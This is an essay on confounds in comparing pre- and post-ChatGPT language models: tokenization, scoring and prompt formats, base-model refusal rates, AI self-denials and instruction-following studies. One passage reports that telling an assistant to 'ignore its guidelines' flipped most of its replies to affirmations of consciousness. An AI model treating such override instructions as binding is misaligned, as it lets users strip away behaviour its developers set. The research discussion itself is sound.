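Multiple-choice scores can depend on how the space before the answer letter is tokenized. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares two ways of tokenizing it, using 15 models and prompts that end in "Answer:". Treating the space and letter as one token raised MMLU accuracy from 37.3% to 38.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 69.4% to 71.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The gap between these two models hardly changed, but Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 72B were so close that the choice of tokenization determined which came first. On HellaSwag, it changed Qwen 2.5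 72B's score by over 11 points.

### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. Each had about 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They shared the same architecture, data sources and training recipe, and tokens that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same embeddings. The tokenizers included GPT-2's, which OPT also uses, and BLOOM's, along with newer ones from Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2.

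The team asked easy questions in five languages, then repeated them with changes such as typing errors, missing accents and unusual characters. The average relative loss of accuracy was 25% with GPT-2's tokenizer, 22% with BLOOM's and 26% with each of the three newer ones, so an old tokenizer doesn't seem to be a particular handicap when prompts are messy. Size didn't help much either. Models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% respectively.

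*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) gives more scores for these models. On an English analogy test, the model with GPT-2's tokenizer scored 76.7% and the one with Qwen's scored 81.3%. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model with GPT-2's tokenizer scored higher, 24.3% against 22.4%. The model with the tokenizer from mBERT, an older multilingual model, scored much lower on the analogies, at 36.1%. Nearly all the tokenizers had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. A tokenizer could plausibly account for a gap of a few points between an old and a new model, but a 40-point gap would need something unusual.

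These models also show that the same number of tokens can represent different amounts of text. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which amounted to 278 gigabytes with one tokenizer and 471 with another. More than half of the text was in languages other than English, so the difference would probably be smaller for an English corpus. Still, researchers who match an old and a new model on training tokens should also compare bytes.

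A tokenizer can affect individual words more than it affects average scores. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how much more probable a string becomes when the vocabulary includes it as one token instead of two. Tokenizers keep common strings whole, so a direct comparison would mix the effect of tokenization with that of frequency. They therefore used the order in which byte-pair encoding adds tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the last few tokens added are much like the first few left out, so a sudden drop in probability at the cutoff must come from splitting the string.

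Splitting a string into more tokens lowered its log-probability by 2.88 nats in a model with 57 million parameters, making it about 17 times less probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the drop was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. Lesci and colleagues didn't test larger models, and their estimate is an average for tokens near the cutoff, so the effect on a particular word could be quite different.

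Tokenizer differences matter for phrases associated with assistants. Most tokenizers don't merge across spaces, so "As an AI" takes at least three tokens, and more if the vocabulary lacks "AI" as a word. A vocabulary built before ChatGPT's release is unlikely to include "ChatGPT", while a newer one may include it as a single token. If a new model gives that name three times the probability an old model does, much of the difference could come from the tokenizers. Researchers should count the tokens in each test phrase under both tokenizers and favour phrases that both split in the same way.

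### Scoring answers with several tokens

A model's probability for an answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Using only the first token's probability is unreliable, because that token may be a whole word in one model and a fragment shared by many words in another.

Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers, so researchers often divide the logarithm of the product by the answer's length. If they measure length in tokens, the score depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models both give a long answer a log-probability of −6 and a short one −2. The first model's tokenizer splits the long answer into two tokens and the second's splits it into four, while both keep the short one whole. Per token, the long answer scores −3 in the first model and −1.5 in the second, and the short answer scores −2 in both. The short answer therefore scores higher in the first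 model and the long one in the second, although the two models give each answer the same probability. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models the same scores.

Another method compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt:

$$\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{"Answer:"}).$$

Correcting scores with a neutral prompt removes the advantage of phrases that a model produces often, whatever the question. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on 15 base models, including two sizes of Pythia. For all 15, dividing by characters gave the highest accuracy on HellaSwag, and the neutral prompt gave the highest on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Because the best method depends on the task, researchers should choose one for each task in advance and use it for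 every model.

The raw probability of an answer is hard to compare across tokenizers even after these corrections. Schaeffer and Koyejo separate it into the probability that the model gives any of the listed options and the probability that it picks this one among them. They measured both in 49 models across four tests and two ways of scoring. In every case, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first part, which has no effect on accuracy. In the earlier test of sycophancy, a good measure would therefore be

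$$\frac{p(\text{Canberra})}{p(\text{Canberra}) + p(\text{Sydney})}.$$

If one tokenizer splits "Canberra" and the other doesn't, this ratio can still be biased, so the test should include many pairs of cities.

### Prompt format as a confound

The layout of a prompt can matter far more than the tokenizer. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning, and the accuracy of Llama 2 13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. Formats that worked well for one model were only slightly more likely than other formats to work well for another, so giving every model the same prompt is not enough to make a comparison fair.

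The scoring method matters too, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with lettered answers. Gu and colleagues collected published results for the harder part of ARC. In those results, Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by about one point when the test compared the probabilities of the answers' text, and by 11 points when the models had to choose a letter.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect with six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data. Two reasonable ways of testing them produced largely opposite rankings. Across 26 small models in four languages, using several prompts and five worked examples gave the most reliable results. Scoring the text of each answer worked better for small models, while scoring the answer letters became more competitive for larger ones.

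Chat markers are the riskiest prompt format. In a new assistant, the marker that opens the user's turn may be a single token that began every training conversation. An old tokenizer splits it into brackets and letters, a string the old model was probably never trained on. Some new base models also have little or no training on these markers. *OPDArena* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 13.9% on five mathematics tests with plain text and 1.4% with Qwen's chat format. The 7B model's average fell from 26.1% to 19.7%.

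Other experiments on the same family gave conflicting results. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reports that the chat format worked best for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems in several languages. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 base models answered every question without a template, whereas the Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with a suitable one. Instruction data in pretraining could be the reason, as with Qwen2.

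### Comparing several formats

Four plain-text formats work with any base model, and each supplies something different.

| Format | What it supplies | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Only the request | The model continues with more questions |
| Transcript labelled "User" and "Assistant" | Two speakers and a helpful role | The labels may mean a chatbot only to the new model |
| Question-and-answer page | A kind of human writing in which answers follow questions | It encourages an expert's manner and makes refusals unlikely |
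| Worked examples | The form, length and tone of a reply | The examples may teach the behaviour under study |

Researchers can learn more from a transcript by also changing its labels, for example by replacing "Assistant" with "Librarian" and leaving everything else alone. If the new model then becomes much less apologetic and the old one doesn't change, the new model has probably learned to associate apologies with the word "Assistant".

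Suppose an old and a new model produce these invented rates of following requests:

| Format | Old model | New model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 8% | 55% | 47 points |
| Transcript | 31% | 60% | 29 points |
| Question-and-answer page | 44% | 71% | 27 points |
| Worked examples | 52% | 68% | 16 points |

The new model leads in every format, but the size of its lead depends on the prompt. A researcher who tried only bare questions would report almost three times the gap found with worked examples. All four gaps belong in the report, along with the median of 28 points. The old model's trouble with bare questions interferes with a study of refusals, but it is part of the behaviour that a study of instruction following measures.

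Another reasonable comparison gives each model its own best format, which here yields 52% against 71%. The researcher should choose the formats on one half of the requests and measure the gap on the other half, because the best of several scores is partly luck. Each format also needs a few wordings, since Sclar and colleagues found that a change of punctuation or spacing can affect scores.

Base models often finish a reply and then write the next question, so researchers should cut the output at the first new speaker label or question heading. They should also limit reply length in characters rather than tokens, because 100 tokens may hold 440 characters in one model and 400 in another.

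## Two worked comparisons: refusals and statements about being an AI

People associate ChatGPT with refusing harmful requests and with calling itself an AI. If a recent base model does either, text from AI assistants in its training data is an obvious possible cause. Researchers have tested both behaviours on models that predate ChatGPT. The old models did refuse, which is fairly direct evidence that a base model can refuse without having trained on ChatGPT's output. They almost never described themselves as AIs, and that result is much harder to interpret.

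### Refusals in base models

In 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested the common assumption that models learn to refuse only in post-training. They used three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and an assistant made from each (Vicuna for LLaMA 1). They gave every model the same 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and always took the most probable next token, so each model gave one fixed reply per request. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a typical phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry", and they read through the replies as a check.

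The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the assistants refused 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals weren't random. Post-training strengthened an existing behaviour, roughly doubling the refusal rate for harmful requests.

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came out after ChatGPT and could have learned to refuse from its replies, so LLaMA 1 was the natural control. It also refused about half of the harmful requests. The newer base models often refused in much the same words as an assistant, whereas LLaMA 1's refusals tended to be short and blunt. It often claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't help, which the researchers call an "incompetent refusal". Vicuna, the assistant version of LLaMA 1, gave long, moralising explanations. The internal mechanisms behind refusals also carried over less well between LLaMA 1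 and Vicuna than between the newer base models and their assistants.

The researchers later tried a version of Pythia-12B trained on deduplicated text. With a prompt that only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", it refused 13% of the harmful requests and often produced nonsense. They then added Vicuna's system prompt, which introduces the conversation as a chat between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". With this prompt, Pythia refused every request, and many of its refusals were of the incompetent kind.

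### The sampling error for 100 prompts

If a model refuses a share $p$ of $n$ requests, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 50% on 100 requests, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The table gives approximate 95% ranges for the old models, based on a version of the calculation that also works near 0% and 100%.

| Model and prompt | Refused | 95% range |
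|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B, speaker labels only | About 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Pythia-12B, speaker labels only | 13% | 8% to 21% |
| Pythia-12B, with Vicuna's system prompt | 100% | 96% to 100% |

The refusal rates in the first two rows differ by about 37 points, with a standard error of 6, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both models predate ChatGPT, so other differences between models can change the refusal rate by this much. A new base model would have to refuse far more often than LLaMA 1 before its date became an interesting explanation.

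If two models each refuse about half of 100 requests, and each gets a separate set, their refusal rates could differ by up to 14 points by chance. Kissane and colleagues gave every model the same requests, which allows a more precise comparison. When the overall rates are similar, the standard error of their difference is about $\sqrt{d}/n$, where $d$ is the number of requests that only one of the two models refuses and $n$ is the total number of requests. If the models disagree on 20 of the 100 requests, the standard error is 4.5 points, compared with 7 for separate sets. Publishing each model's result for each request lets others make this calculation.

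These ranges account only for uncertainty from the choice of requests. Adding the system prompt raised Pythia's refusal rate by 87 percentage points, many times the sampling error. Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes.

The prompts in their main test also differed between models. The Qwen base model worked with the chat markers of its own assistant. Gemma 2 mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until the researchers changed the label "model" to "assistant" and added colons. LLaMA 1 received plain speaker labels. The researchers left out Vicuna's system prompt because it might have shown the base model how to behave, and the Pythia result suggests they were right to. The old and new models refused at similar rates, but a difference might still appear if all three had the same plain-text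 prompt.

### What an incompetent refusal means

A model can write "I cannot" because a request is harmful or because the speaker it is imitating doesn't know the answer. One of the researchers suggested that LLaMA 1's refusals come from sentences such as "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to", which are very common online. On a forum, this is often an honest reply, but a test that checks only the opening words counts it as a refusal.

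*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats the two kinds of refusal as separate behaviours and trains models on a different dataset for each. It does this because ordinary assistants learn them from different data at different stages, so a difference between the two may only reflect training history. An old base model has had neither kind of training, so a researcher has to choose requests carefully to tell its two kinds of refusal apart.

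The 3% refusal rate on harmless requests is helpful but not conclusive, because harmless requests are often easier than harmful ones. Almost any web page about food could help a model list three healthy snacks, but few pages explain how to make a bomb. A model that output "I don't know" whenever a task was difficult would refuse more of the harmful requests even if harm had no effect on its responses.

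A better test would pair each harmful request with an equally difficult neutral prompt. For example, a request for instructions for making an explosive could be paired with one for making soap from raw ingredients. If LLaMA 1 refused 50% of the harmful requests and 45% of the neutral ones, most of its refusals would have little to do with harm. If the rates were 50% and 5%, it would be distinguishing between the two.

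Pythia's 100% refusal rate needs this check even more, since a model that refuses every harmful request may also refuse every harmless one. The result shows that describing a polite AI assistant can bring out refusals in a model that never trained on ChatGPT's replies. Running the same prompt with 100 harmless requests would show whether Pythia also distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and would take very little computing time.

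### Other explanations for the refusals

Other researchers responded that the newer models were not trained on unaltered web text. Gemma 2's developers describe safety filtering, and Qwen2's describe adding instruction data. Either could lead to refusals even if no ChatGPT conversations had leaked into the training data. The researcher who made this point in most detail later withdrew it as a general explanation, because LLaMA 1 also refused. But filtering and ChatGPT text together could still explain why newer base models refuse more fluently.

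Another reply was that a refusal is simply a likely continuation. A base model predicts what an "Assistant" would say, and people in helping jobs often turn down harmful requests. Changing the label to "Henchman" would test this explanation, because a henchman would probably refuse less often. If LLaMA 1's refusal rate fell from 50% to 10% with the new label, most of its refusals would depend on the kind of person it was imitating.

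Kissane and colleagues also raised the problem of low ability. LLaMA 1 sometimes only repeated the instruction, so its refusals may be blunt because it is weaker at writing rather than because it had no ChatGPT text to learn from. Low ability could also hide refusals in Pythia-12B. If half of its replies were nonsense, 13 refusals in 100 replies would be 26% of the coherent ones.

### Later evidence on refusals

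Later work confirms that base models refuse, but the rates vary widely. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that the base models it tested refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 direct requests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 47.5% and a Ministral model refused 29.5%. All three models were released after ChatGPT, so knowing only that a base model is recent doesn't help much in predicting how often it will refuse.

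Kissane and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues with an earlier finding that a third old model, the base version of Llama 2 7B, refuses harmful requests.

LLaMA 1 and Pythia show that a base model can refuse without having trained on ChatGPT's replies, but not how much those replies change the frequency or style of refusals in a modern model. Measuring that would take a clean ablation, with one version of a modern base model trained on the replies and one trained without them. Testing both versions on paired harmful and harmless requests would show whether the replies affect how the models respond to harm or only how they word refusals. A third model, trained without the safety filter, would show how much the filter contributes.

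*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a similar experiment that added passages of reflection on safety, rather than ChatGPT replies, to the pretraining text. It compared base models trained with and without these passages, before any fine-tuning. Attempts to draw harmful text from the ordinary model succeeded 9.89% of the time, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions trained with the passages. Pretraining text can evidently change this kind of behaviour before post-training begins. But the passages were meant to make the model safer, so ChatGPT replies picked up by accident could have a much smaller effect.

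### Šekrst's test of AI denials

The second comparison concerns what models write about themselves. Šekrst gave her forty test items to the 66 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and OLMo 2 1B already mentioned, two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, and three post-trained versions of OLMo 2. She fixed the items before the main runs. The models produced about 90,000 continuations in total.

Twelve items measure the probability of the next word after an opening such as "As an AI language model, I don't have". Ten others concern claims about a model's inner life, for example that it is conscious or in pain. Each appears in five prompts:

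- a plain question
- a story in which someone puts the question to a chatbot
- a question about what produced a quoted sentence
- an indirect report of what a model said
- the plain question again, after a statement that the model has no inner life

Every checkpoint produced 1,250 continuations, 25 for each combination. Another ten items compare the probabilities of sentences such as "I feel anxious today", "I run on GPUs today" and "You feel anxious today". The last eight items are chat requests, which Šekrst gave only to the post-trained models.

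She predicted that OLMo 2's newer corpus would teach its base model the standard AI denials, but the prediction failed. The clearest test used the opening above with six possible next words: feelings, emotions, opinions, access, hands and data. The table gives the probabilities of two of them, scaled so that all six add up to 1.

| Model | "feelings" | "access" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, end of training | 0.0048 | 0.94 |
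| OLMo 2 1B base, after 4 trillion tokens | 0.0013 | 0.96 |
| OLMo 2 1B after supervised fine-tuning | 0.246 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 1B, finished assistant | 0.213 | 0.25 |

OLMo 2's base model gave "feelings" a lower probability than Pythia did, but the difference is too small to matter. From 147 billion tokens onwards, OLMo 2's probability moved between 0.0006 and 0.016 with no clear trend, while Pythia's moved between 0.0005 and 0.019 from step 2,000 onwards.

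Both base models complete the sentence much as a person would, since people write about not having access to something far more often than about not having feelings. Pythia, the older model, is much more likely to produce "access" than "feelings" even though its corpus has no ChatGPT text, so ordinary English is enough to explain the same pattern in OLMo 2.

Supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates example conversations, multiplied the probability of "feelings" by about 190. It used only about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. The probability of "opinions" also rose, to 0.297, so the training made several typical denials about as likely as "access" rather than teaching the model a single phrase.

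This jump is the study's firmest result, and it doesn't depend on Pythia. Both figures come from the same model, so differences in size, tokenizer or pretraining corpus can't explain it. The chat format can't explain it either, because the prompt was the same plain text each time.

OLMo 2's base model also had a final stage of pretraining on selected text, which included instruction data. In Šekrst's eight checkpoints from that stage, the probability of "feelings" never exceeded 0.0021. Instruction data in pretraining therefore doesn't necessarily teach a model to deny having feelings. For example, a set of language tasks rewritten as instructions may never mention an AI.

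One weakness of the opening as a test of contamination is that assistants also say they don't have access to things, such as live information. Relative to its size, OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contains "I don't have access" about seven times as often as Dolma v1.7, the stand-in for its pretraining corpus. A base model that had learned from ChatGPT could therefore also choose "access". The flat result counts against OLMo 2 having learned to deny having feelings, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned nothing from chatbot conversations. An opening that people and assistants usually complete with different words would be a better test.

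### First-person statements in the base models

The two base models did differ in how often they wrote in the first person as an AI. Pythia-410M did so in 62 of 42,500 continuations (0.15%), and OLMo 2's base model in 765 of 40,000 (1.9%). Šekrst read all 62 Pythia continuations and judged them accidental.

About 74% of OLMo 2's statements about being an AI came from the story prompt, which already contains a chatbot that is about to answer. These statements appeared in about 7% of continuations of that prompt but only 0.8% of replies to the plain question. Šekrst concludes that the base model had learned to write about machines that describe themselves, but not to speak as one by default.

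The overall rates exaggerate the gap somewhat, because 12 of Pythia's 34 checkpoints come from its first 1,000 training steps, when it could hardly write. If all 62 statements came from the other 22 checkpoints, Pythia's rate for those checkpoints would be 0.23%. Leaving out OLMo 2's two earliest checkpoints, which produced no such statements, raises its rate to 2.0%, still about nine times as high as Pythia's.

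Token count is an unlikely explanation. OLMo 2 was already making first-person AI statements after 147 billion tokens, about half as many as Pythia was trained on in total.

Size is harder to rule out, because OLMo 2 1B is much larger than Pythia-410M. When continuing the story, a very small model may lose track of the fact that the speaker is a chatbot, or fail to write its reply in the first person. The final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B is much closer in size to OLMo 2 1B, and Šekrst has released all the continuations, including 1,250 from this checkpoint. OLMo 2's last checkpoint before the selected text made first-person AI statements in 1.8% of cases, or about 23 in 1,250. At Pythia-410M's overall rate, we would expect about 2. Counting these statements in Pythia-1.4B's continuations could settle much of the question without any new training.

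The remaining difficulty is that Dolma only approximates the text OLMo 2 was trained on, so Šekrst's phrase counts may be wrong for the real corpus. She argues that the prediction failed because the standard denial was present in pretraining but too rare to become a habit. That explanation could hold even if the counts were fairly far off. If "as an AI language model" were ten times as common in the real corpus as in Dolma, its rate would still be only about a thousandth of the rate in the fine-tuning data.

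The first-person statements in stories are harder to trace. OLMo 2 could have learned them from chatbot transcripts, or from journalism and fiction about chatbots. Both became more common after Pythia's corpus was collected, though only the transcripts are assistant text. We can't tell which source it was by counting stock phrases, since journalists often quote chatbots word for word.

Šekrst compared first-person sentences with similar sentences about someone else's mind, such as "You feel anxious today", by subtracting the second group's average log-probability per token from the first's. The difference was +0.36 for Pythia-410M, +0.04 for Pythia-1.4B and +0.15 for OLMo 2's base model. The two Pythia models were trained on the same old corpus but differ by 0.32, and the newer OLMo 2 falls between them. Comparing OLMo 2 with only Pythia-410M would therefore suggest that newer models score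 lower, while comparing it with only Pythia-1.4B would suggest the opposite. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2's figure fell by 0.51 to −0.36, a larger change than the gap between any two of the base models.

### How far the chat format matters

Šekrst tested the post-trained versions of OLMo 2 both with their usual chat format and with the same plain text that the base model received. The next table shows how much the format changed their behaviour.

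| Behaviour | Base, plain text | Fine-tuned, plain text | Fine-tuned, chat format | Finished assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person AI statement | 1.8% | 7.1% | 31.1% | 33.8% |
| Denial after a plain question | 41.2% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 58.8% |
| Denial after being told it has no inner life | 53.6% | 52.8% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

The base model's denial rates look high because the test counts any continuation with words such as "no" or "I don't" as a denial, and people often write those words. The rates are useful only for comparison with the other columns.

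Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of first-person AI statements by 29.3 points in the chat format but only 5.3 points in plain text. The plain-text figure may understate what the model learned, because the fine-tuning used chat markers. A researcher who compares an assistant in its chat format with an old base model in plain text could still easily mistake an effect of the format for one of the training data.

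The finished assistant's statements also depended heavily on the request. When it was asked whether it was conscious, 23 of 25 replies were denials. When it was told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 were affirmations. When it was asked for a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 described a human day, with walks by a river or jogs in the park. With only 25 replies per request, the 95% range for the affirmation rate is 57% to 89%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the contrast with the first request is clear. A single question about consciousness is therefore a poor measure of how a model describes itself, whether the model is old or new.

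The Pythia result shows that human writing is enough to explain why a small base model completes the denial with "access", but it doesn't explain why OLMo 2 wrote more first-person AI statements in stories. A good next step would be to run the story prompts on the 1.7-billion-parameter models that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on different corpora with the same tokenizer and recipe. If the model trained on the Pile makes as many of these statements as the models trained on newer web text, OLMo 2 probably wrote more because of its size or training recipe. If the models trained on newer text make more, the deciding test would be to train a model on one of those newer corpora with the chatbot transcripts removed but the news and fiction about chatbots kept.

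### A survey of 206 open models

A much broader study also points to supervised fine-tuning. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave 206 open models a questionnaire with 48 scored statements about themselves. Of these models, 82 were base models, 101 were finished assistants and 23 came from intermediate stages of post-training.

Half of the statements, such as "I tend to be lazy", concern distress, loss of control, faults and questionable ambitions. The other half, such as "Even little things can make me happy", concern warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Each half gives a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more agreement.

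The researchers could compare the scores of 67 base models with those of their post-trained versions. The warmth score rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average. The average change in the distress score was only 0.04, but there were large increases in some pairs and large decreases in others. Among base models, size had little relation to the distress score (a correlation of +0.11), but larger assistants tended to score lower (−0.42).

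In the OLMo families, which have public intermediate stages, the large changes in the distress score happened at supervised fine-tuning. For OLMo 2 13B, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.24 to 0.48, and the later stages hardly changed it. Its warmth score rose from 0.14 to 0.72 and then fell to 0.65. This agrees with Šekrst's result for the 1B model, although the two studies measure different things.

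Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that differences in format complicate the comparison between base models and assistants. In a pilot test, a base model gave usable answers about 5% of the time in a chat format and about 50% in plain text, so they allowed base models to produce only numbers on the answer scale, while most assistants answered freely in their chat formats. The average rise of 0.20 therefore combines the effects of post-training and the change in format. Šekrst's plain-text runs suggest that format could matter a great deal.

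Restricting the answers also makes it hard to notice when a model doesn't understand a statement. A model that chose numbers at random would score about 0.5 on both scales. The median base model scored 0.43 for distress and 0.47 for warmth, while the median assistant scored 0.66 for warmth. Some of the rise in warmth may therefore come from assistants understanding the statements better. Consistency across 62 pairs doesn't rule this out, because better understanding could raise the score in every pair.

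The two studies also found opposite tendencies in base models. In the survey, base models agreed with the distress statements slightly more, by 0.09, when answering as a typical person than when answering as themselves. In Šekrst's sentence pairs, they gave "I feel anxious today" and similar sentences a higher probability on average than the versions about someone else. Both results could be right, because choosing a number on a scale is a very different task from assigning a probability to a sentence.

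Comparing a base model with its own assistant can't show whether the base model had already learned some of an assistant's self-description from the web. An older family such as Pythia, which isn't in the survey's sample, would help, since its base models could answer the same questionnaire under the same restrictions. LLaMA 1 and Vicuna would be more informative because they would allow a difference-in-differences comparison with newer pairs. If Vicuna's warmth score were 0.35 higher than LLaMA 1's, but newer assistants scored on average only 0.20 higher than their base models, the newer base models might already have acquired part of the assistant's warmth. A difference of about 0.20 between Vicuna and LLaMA 1 would give no sign of that. Changes in individual pairs vary widely, so a convincing test would need several old families, each with the same post-training as a newer one.

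## Instruction following in models trained before ChatGPT

The main evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis is that it takes very little work to get a base model to answer requests. This evidence is more convincing when the model's corpus predates ChatGPT.

Even with an old corpus, assistant text can enter an experiment through the prompt or fine-tuning examples used to make the base model answer. An AI judge can also score replies higher for sounding like its own.

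### Long prompts in 2021 and 2022

The earliest experiments avoid these problems because ChatGPT didn't exist yet. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put a prompt of about 4,600 words before every request to a base model. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the prompt without much planning. Anthropic had pretrained the models, which had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and books. The paper came out in December 2021, so the corpus must be at least 11 months older than ChatGPT.

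The researchers wrote about 200 pairs of replies and checked which one each model favoured. The prompt made the models choose the better reply more often, and larger models did better with it. It even helped with harmful requests, although none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing one.

Contractors also compared the models' replies about 6,000 times. They preferred larger models up to 13 billion parameters, and seemed to like replies less when the prompt had only one conversation. These comparisons don't measure how much a prompt adds, because Askell and colleagues left out models without one, expecting them to drift out of the conversation format.

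The prompt consists of requests and replies, so it is assistant text, and the experiment shows how little of it a large model needs to act as an assistant. The prompt worked less well on small models. It made their Python code worse but improved the code of the 13B and 52B models. If a small old model fails to act as an assistant after a long prompt, its size may be the reason.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., March 2022), the InstructGPT paper, directly compared prompting with post-training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team kept the one their reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's replies to plain GPT-3's in 85% of cases, and to prompted GPT-3's in 71%.

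Percentages understate the prompt's effect. It cut the odds in InstructGPT's favour from 5.7:1 to 2.4:1. In chess ratings, where a given difference in points always corresponds to the same odds, the gap shrank from about 300 points to 156. An hour or two of work on the prompt closed about half the gap, and a longer search might have closed more. The remaining gap is evidence that post-training did something this prompt could not.

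Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of two collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labelers rated the resulting models about as highly as GPT-3 with the prompt. They rated a version trained on labelers' replies to only about 13,000 prompts more highly. The kind of example evidently mattered more than the number. The collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted the model to write something.

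### LLaMA 1 and 1,000 examples

Zhou and colleagues turned LLaMA 1 into the assistant LIMA by training it on 1,000 examples. This is stronger evidence than the same experiment on a recent base model would be, because the examples might only bring out what a recent model had learned from chatbot conversations. Any such conversations in LLaMA 1's corpus would have to be in the 9% for which Meta gives no dates, since the rest predates ChatGPT.

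Human judges rated LIMA's answers as equal or better in 46% of comparisons with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's davinci-003. These were finished products with different base models, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of the 1,000 examples. A second model that Zhou and colleagues made from the same 65B LLaMA is a better comparison. They trained it on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, whose replies davinci-003 had written. The judges tended to prefer LIMA, so neither AI-written replies nor many more examples were necessary.

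Zhou and colleagues also read 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, and judged that the other 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of the 50 prompts resembled a training example in format. On a set of 20 prompts that didn't, LIMA failed 4 times, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the formats in its examples. With so few prompts, though, the true failure rate could be from about 8% to 42%. LIMA could also hold a conversation over several turns, although none of its training examples had more than one.

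The study has two limits as a test of what human writing teaches. The five models that judges compared with LIMA did not include LLaMA 1 with a good prompt, so we don't know how much fine-tuning added beyond prompting. And although people wrote the examples, the researchers made many of them read like an assistant's replies. They wrote 200 replies in 2023 in a tone that suited an AI assistant, discarded Stack Exchange answers that used the first person, and changed wikiHow's usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer". LIMA is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to answer requests without ChatGPT text in pretraining, but poor evidence that ordinary human writing produces an assistant's manner.

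### Prompting Llama 2 without fine-tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did without fine-tuning. They first measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama 2's assistant version answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base model ranked each token in the answers, given the text before it. The assistant's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that the base model ranked lower were often stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

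Lin and colleagues consider this direct evidence for the hypothesis, but it is easy to overinterpret. The base model predicted each token with the assistant's answer up to that point in its context, and a good opening makes a good continuation much more likely. In an answer of 200 tokens, about 45 would still not be the base model's first choice. Hewitt and colleagues make a related objection using chess. A weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but it could still be very hard to work out which of the other 5% of moves to change.

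The more practical test used URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt containing general instructions for an assistant and three examples of requests with replies. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. With a bare template, Llama 2 7B averaged 3.16 across the five measures. Ordinary examples raised the average to 3.42 and URIAL raised it to 4.34, close to the 4.36 scored by Meta's assistant version. For the 70B model, URIAL scored 4.69 and Meta's assistant version scored 4.60.

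Llama 2's data ends in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so its results count as pre-ChatGPT evidence. Mistral 7B scored higher than Llama 2 7B with URIAL, but the study doesn't establish when Mistral's data ends, so the Mistral results can't serve as a control.

Lin and colleagues, however, wrote the three replies in URIAL's prompt to resemble those of ChatGPT and similar assistants. Each reply restates the question in an engaging way, gives a detailed list where that makes sense and ends with a friendly summary. The prompt's general instructions come from Meta's assistant. Llama 2 had never trained on ChatGPT's replies, but its prompt contained careful imitations of them, and GPT-4 scored its answers.

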